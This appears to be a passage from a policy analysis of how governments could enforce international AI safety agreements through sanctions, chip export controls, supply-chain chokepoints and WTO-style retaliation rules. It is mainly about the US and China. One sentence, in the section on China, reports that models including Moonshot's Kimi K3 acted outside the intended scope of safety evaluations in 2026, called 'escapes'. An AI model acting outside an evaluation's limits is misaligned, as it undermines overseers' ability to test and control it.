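| What the developer needs | European customers | Dollar payments | Chips made with American tools | American goods and software | Leaders who can travel |
| Would anyone see a breach? | Missing paperwork, yes; an untested internal model, probably not | Payments leave records, but skipped tests do not | Smuggling is often hidden, and chips do not show what they trained | Shipments leave records, but skipped tests do not | A company's sale is public, but a skipped test may not be |
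| Cost to the state | Users lose a model, and Washington may retaliate | Banks lose business, and others look for ways round the dollar | Lost chip sales and stronger Chinese competitors | Lost exports and Chinese retaliation | Founders move abroad earlier |
| Tied to unsafe conduct? | Yes | Not so far | Not so far | Not so far | Not so far |
| Can the state lift it? | Yes, model by model | Yes, but emergencies often last for years | Yes, by licence | Yes, by unanimous vote | Yes, and China did |
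| How soon it hurts | At once after an order, but investigations take months | Within days | When the developer needs more chips | Within weeks, if the developer has no other supplier | At once for the person |
| Used for AI safety? | Yes, but only to demand information | No | No | No | No |

### Strength and conduct

The US government could add unsafe releases to the grounds for a financial sanction or a listing without changing how either tool works. The chip controls would need a bigger change, because their purpose is to limit China's computing power.

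A penalty meant to weaken a country can still have some safety value, because a country with fewer chips will probably take longer to train a dangerous model, which gives everyone else time to prepare. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development that would keep the chip restrictions on China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he also thought a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. It is hard to ask a government for cooperation while arguing in the same essay that its companies should fall further behind. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

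A second problem with using chips this way is that once Washington has cut off a developer's chips, it can no longer threaten to do so in response to a breach, and can only offer to sell some. That offer could be large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes such sales, estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. But the offer gives Washington leverage only if Beijing wants the chips. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

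*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments let a developer gather large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to safety oversight. An agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would also keep those chips from uncertified countries, as in Trager and colleagues' plan. A careful developer in Beijing could therefore get chips denied to a careless one in California. That is the plan's attraction, and probably also why it would struggle in Congress, where many supporters of chip controls want the United States to stay ahead of China however well China behaves.

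Other coalition plans mix the two aims. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies build AI infrastructure together, with joint safety research and common rules for reporting incidents. Its stated aim is to shift relative progress towards democracies rather than to speed up progress overall. China could not join by testing its models, because membership depends on how a country is governed.

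### Who controls the supply chain

Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers. The main steps are listed below. The figures for Nvidia and TSMC come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and the figure for chip ownership comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

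| Step | Who dominates it | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 60% of AI compute | United States |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip | Taiwan |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, then Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that apply them | Several companies, including Tokyo Electron | Japan |
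| Rare-earth refining | Chinese companies, with over 90% | China |
| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with about 71% | United States |

The last column is a simplification, because a company's headquarters and its factories can be in different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, split the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded both. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link proves government control. Both can still matter for enforcement. For example, TSMC has a factory in Arizona, where American officials can give orders directly instead of relying on the foreign direct product rule.

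### The United States

The United States could do more alone than any other country. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there. Congress could also require the five companies that own most of the chips to refuse any very large training run unless the customer agreed to an evaluation. That would cover about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, including chips those companies keep abroad.

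Such a law would also affect foreign developers, because a system's location does not determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless suppliers must check their customers. A cloud company that knows who its customers are can also ask them for a test result.

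The United States needs other countries for the rest. It cannot send inspectors to a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent, it relies on the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and it needs imported magnets.

The United States' willingness to make commitments is the weak point, because President Trump sees the contest with China as all or nothing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* quotes his post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes that he regards his own leadership and regulatory authority as enough protection. His officials have interfered with American developers when they saw a security risk, but they have been less willing to promise another country that they will do so.

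### China

China can order its own developers to test or delay a model, and it can do this faster than Congress could pass a law. Its control of rare earths is its strongest means of hurting other countries.

China's computing power is much smaller. Estimates of its share of the world's AI compute range from just over 5 per cent to about 11 per cent. The low figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, covers chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled ones. The high figure, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, measures electrical power instead of computing speed, which overstates the computing power of less efficient chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, though the true number could be less than half that or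 more than double.

Huawei's flagship AI data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, gives a better sense of scale than the national shares. It is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. They estimated that it has about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far behind Colossus 2.

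The gap matters a great deal commercially but makes little difference to a compute limit. If Horinger's chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, as assumed earlier for H100s, the site would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under four days and 10²⁶ in about five weeks. Even at the bottom of the range, it would reach 10²⁶ in less than three months. China could therefore exceed any of the proposed limits with a single site 7 per cent of the size of the American one.

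China is much less able to supply other countries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory, and would be only about 11 per cent even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could make that year. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home. For the next few years, a country that loses access to Nvidia's chips is unlikely to get enough from Huawei to replace them.

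Beijing has reasons to want safer models. According to the German Marshall Fund, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is among the models that acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation in 2026, so escapes are no longer only an American problem. But Chinese officials would probably accept tests much sooner than a limit that froze today's shares of compute, which would leave China with about a tenth of the total.

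### Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan

These four governments could stop most of the world's supply of AI chips, and any one of them could cause a severe shortage on its own. How soon the shortage began would depend on which government acted. If Taiwan stopped exports, Nvidia would run short within months. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling new machines, the existing ones would keep working, and a shortage might take years to develop unless ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts.

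Taiwan is the least free to act. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a symbiosis in which American companies design chips and Taiwanese factories mass-produce them. North American customers provided about 70 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. It could enforce an agreement that Washington supported, but hardly one that Washington opposed. China would also object to Taiwan signing anything as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and a compute agreement could do something similar.

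The Dutch government has already accepted some economic cost from export controls. Under American pressure, it has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019, although China still provided more than a third of the company's sales in 2024. The government would probably go further if it acted with other countries, but it would be unlikely to go first.

South Korea is strong in memory chips but weak in data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips there, and estimate that a new data centre takes 40 months to build. Cutting off memory would hurt both Nvidia and Huawei. But SK Hynix and Samsung both have large memory factories in China, and Beijing could disrupt their operations within a day.

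Japan has tried a penalty of this sort, with discouraging results. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers need. Korean factories kept running, their owners found other sources, and the Korean government paid for local production. Japan relaxed the controls in 2023, when relations improved. Japan's suppliers are harder to replace for the most advanced chips, but the episode suggests that customers start looking for substitutes as soon as they hear such a threat.

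All four would be far more useful enforcing an agreement together with the United States. If only one of them refused to supply a country, that country's developers might find another supplier or an older machine, but they would have no supplier for the best chips if all of them refused.

### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU can keep a model off its market without anyone's permission. It has little power over training, because it hosts less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is unlikely to change soon. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest for its planned AI "gigafactories", but a year later nobody had started building one.

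A ban would hurt Europe because it depends on foreign models, so the EU would do better to act with other countries. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of Chinese and Western strengths, suggests that in some areas the combined size of several markets may matter more than national self-sufficiency. If the developer in the earlier example, with a turnover of €20 billion, made 15 per cent of its sales in the EU, a year's exclusion would reduce its profit by €1.2 billion. If Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together accounted for another 15 per cent and acted at the same time, it would lose €2.4 billion. Customers would also complain less if their competitors in neighbouring countries had lost the same product.

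Britain's main contribution is its skill in testing. It could run evaluations for countries that have no testing institute and lend staff to the EU's small evaluation unit. It also has some legal power because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British officials could summon the people who run a frontier developer, which few other governments outside the United States and China can do. Using that power against Google's wishes would be risky, because the company could move more of its work to California and other developers could stop sending their models to Britain's institute.

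### Countries that host data centres

The Gulf states, Singapore and Malaysia own few of the models trained on their territory, but they control the data centres. The United Arab Emirates has announced 5 gigawatts of AI data centres and Saudi Arabia 3.5, according to Europe 2031. At one kilowatt per H100, the Emirati sites could power five million H100s. Stanford HAI put the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million. Some of the announced sites may never open.

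Whether a host uses that control depends on what it fears losing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States, so a two-month inspection before opening would erase the UAE's advantage in speed. But they also estimate that a three-month delay would cost $178 million for a US data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. That is less than 2 per cent of its value, which a developer might well accept in return for cheap land and a helpful government. Inspecting a site after it opened would cost even less.

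War has weakened the UAE's position. If the fighting between the United States and Iran were prolonged, the UAE would fall from first to sixth of ten countries in the same model, because of delays and higher construction and insurance costs. A government worried about keeping its investors may not want to start inspecting them.

Malaysia has a more basic problem with tracking the servers that leave its ports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is very large, though it doesn't prove smuggling, because countries sometimes record the same shipment differently. A country that cannot account for its server exports would need help before it could certify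 how its remaining servers were being used.

Because Huawei sells few chips abroad, the hosts depend on American chips, and Washington could require inspections as a condition of supply. The hosts could also agree on a common rule. Otherwise, a developer that disliked inspections in Abu Dhabi could take its next project to Johor.

### Verdict on a compute agreement

The United States and China could enforce a compute agreement against almost any other country. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. A deal between them would therefore cover most frontier training as soon as it took effect. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan joined, they could also deny newcomers the chips needed to start training.

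No group of states could enforce a compute limit without both the United States and China. The United States alone could restrict most of the world's compute, but Horinger shows how little China would need to exceed the limit. China alone could stop its own developers but not American ones. The suppliers could not enforce a limit that either country opposed, and the EU has too few data centres for a limit there to matter much.

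Even two willing states would have many sites to inspect. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large AI data centres, finished or under construction, by July 2026, only three of them in China. All these sites together account for about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, so inspectors who visited every one would still miss most of it. Belfield also concedes that plans like his would be much less attractive if developers could spread training across many sites.

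The bigger obstacle is that neither government has shown any sign of accepting a limit that would set it back in the race with the other. They could therefore carry out a compute agreement, but for now it is not politically feasible. Even without China, the United States and Taiwan could begin tracking new chips from the factory, at fairly little cost to their companies.

### Verdict on an evaluation agreement

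An evaluation agreement could start smaller. The EU already has a law and a market, Britain has testers, and several host countries have facilities that developers want to use. If these governments accepted one another's results, a developer would take a test once instead of five times. The agreement would therefore benefit developers as well as place demands on them, and these governments could offer it without waiting for Congress or Beijing.

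Such a group could put real pressure on American developers and on Chinese ones with foreign customers. It could put almost no pressure on a company that trained and sold its models at home and kept the best one for internal use. Restraining companies like that would require the American and Chinese governments, which would have to be willing to delay models developed in their own countries after a bad result.

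An evaluation agreement would cost less than a compute agreement, but the cost would fall unevenly. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the six earn on average about a thirtieth as much as the two American companies do. If an evaluation cost every company the same amount, it would take about thirty times as large a share of revenue from the average Chinese company as from the average American one. Free testing would be an inexpensive way to remove the objection that the cost is uneven.

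Washington and Beijing may not need a treaty to begin cooperating. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but that the leaders did not need to go that far. They could make cooperation politically easier by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. After that, each could test its own models with a shared method and exchange some of the results. This informal agreement would be weak because either side could stop at any time, but it is still the most likely kind for the first few years.

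### If the United States or China breaks the agreement

Suppose the United States and China have both signed an agreement, and the White House then lets an American developer finish a banned training run because officials think a rival is about to overtake it. No higher authority can punish the United States for this. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. International courts have had little more success in holding either country to its obligations. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment in favour of Nicaragua, and in 2016 China rejected a ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

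Other states would therefore have to act with their own tools. The EU could fine the developer and exclude the model from its market. Taiwan and the other suppliers could in theory cut off every American data centre, but doing so would wreck their own companies. Restricting access to the dollar would not work against the United States, which issues it. China is the only state that could impose a heavy loss on the United States and might be willing to, mainly by restricting exports of rare earths and magnets.

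More countries would oppose a breach by China. The United States could block dollar payments, tighten the rules on rented chips and stop any H200 sales it had allowed. Its allies could withhold chipmaking tools and memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions. But the United States and its allies already apply much of this pressure, and the Chinese government, which has spent years preparing for it, will have stockpiles.

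So each side can hurt the other without any higher enforcer. Whether it would do so is a separate matter. Let *q* be the chance that a penalty ends the breach, *B* the benefit to the injured state if it does, *C* what the penalty costs that state directly, and *R* the cost of the retaliation that follows. The injured state has a reason to act when

*q* × *B* > *C* + *R*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ending an American breach is worth $100 billion to China, and that China thinks a rare-earth ban has a 50% chance of ending it. The expected benefit of the ban is then $50 billion. If the ban would cost China $10 billion in lost sales and $30 billion in American retaliation, China would impose it. If the United States could raise the cost of its retaliation to $45 billion, the ban would cost China $55 billion, and China would let the breach pass. More mutual dependence does not necessarily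 improve enforcement, because it raises the cost of punishing a breach as well as the penalty for committing one.

Trade law offers a way to limit retaliation. The World Trade Organization cannot force countries to comply, but its panels decide who broke a rule, and its arbitrators set how much the injured side may retaliate. In 2019 they allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of subsidies to Airbus. In 2020 they allowed the EU to put tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods because of subsidies to Boeing. Both sides imposed the tariffs, then suspended them in 2021 for five years. Neither started a wider trade war over aircraft, perhaps because each knew in advance how far the other was entitled to go.

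A similar clause in an AI agreement could set out how many tonnes of rare earths China could withhold for each month that the United States continued a banned training run, and how many chips the United States could withhold if China did the same. But the aircraft dispute, which began in 2004, took fifteen years to produce its first authorised tariffs, while a training run takes a few months. The United States has also blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a strong state may be able to shut down a court that cannot overrule it. An AI panel would need to reach a decision in days and keep working if one of its two main members walked out, and no existing body of this kind does both.

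The other possible penalty is that the injured side resumes its own training, as in Fearon's model. This is quick and needs no court, but it would deter the two countries unequally. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and says the United States has about seven times as much compute. The United States would probably stay ahead if both sides resumed training, so China's threat to resume would worry Washington much less than the American threat would worry Beijing.

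China would therefore want a stronger tool in reserve, and rare earths are the obvious choice. That gives it a reason to keep the United States dependent on its magnets. The United States is trying to end that dependence as fast as it can, and China is trying to end its own dependence on American chips. Every mine or chip factory that succeeds will make one country less vulnerable to the other's pressure, which will leave slightly less leverage to enforce a future agreement between them.
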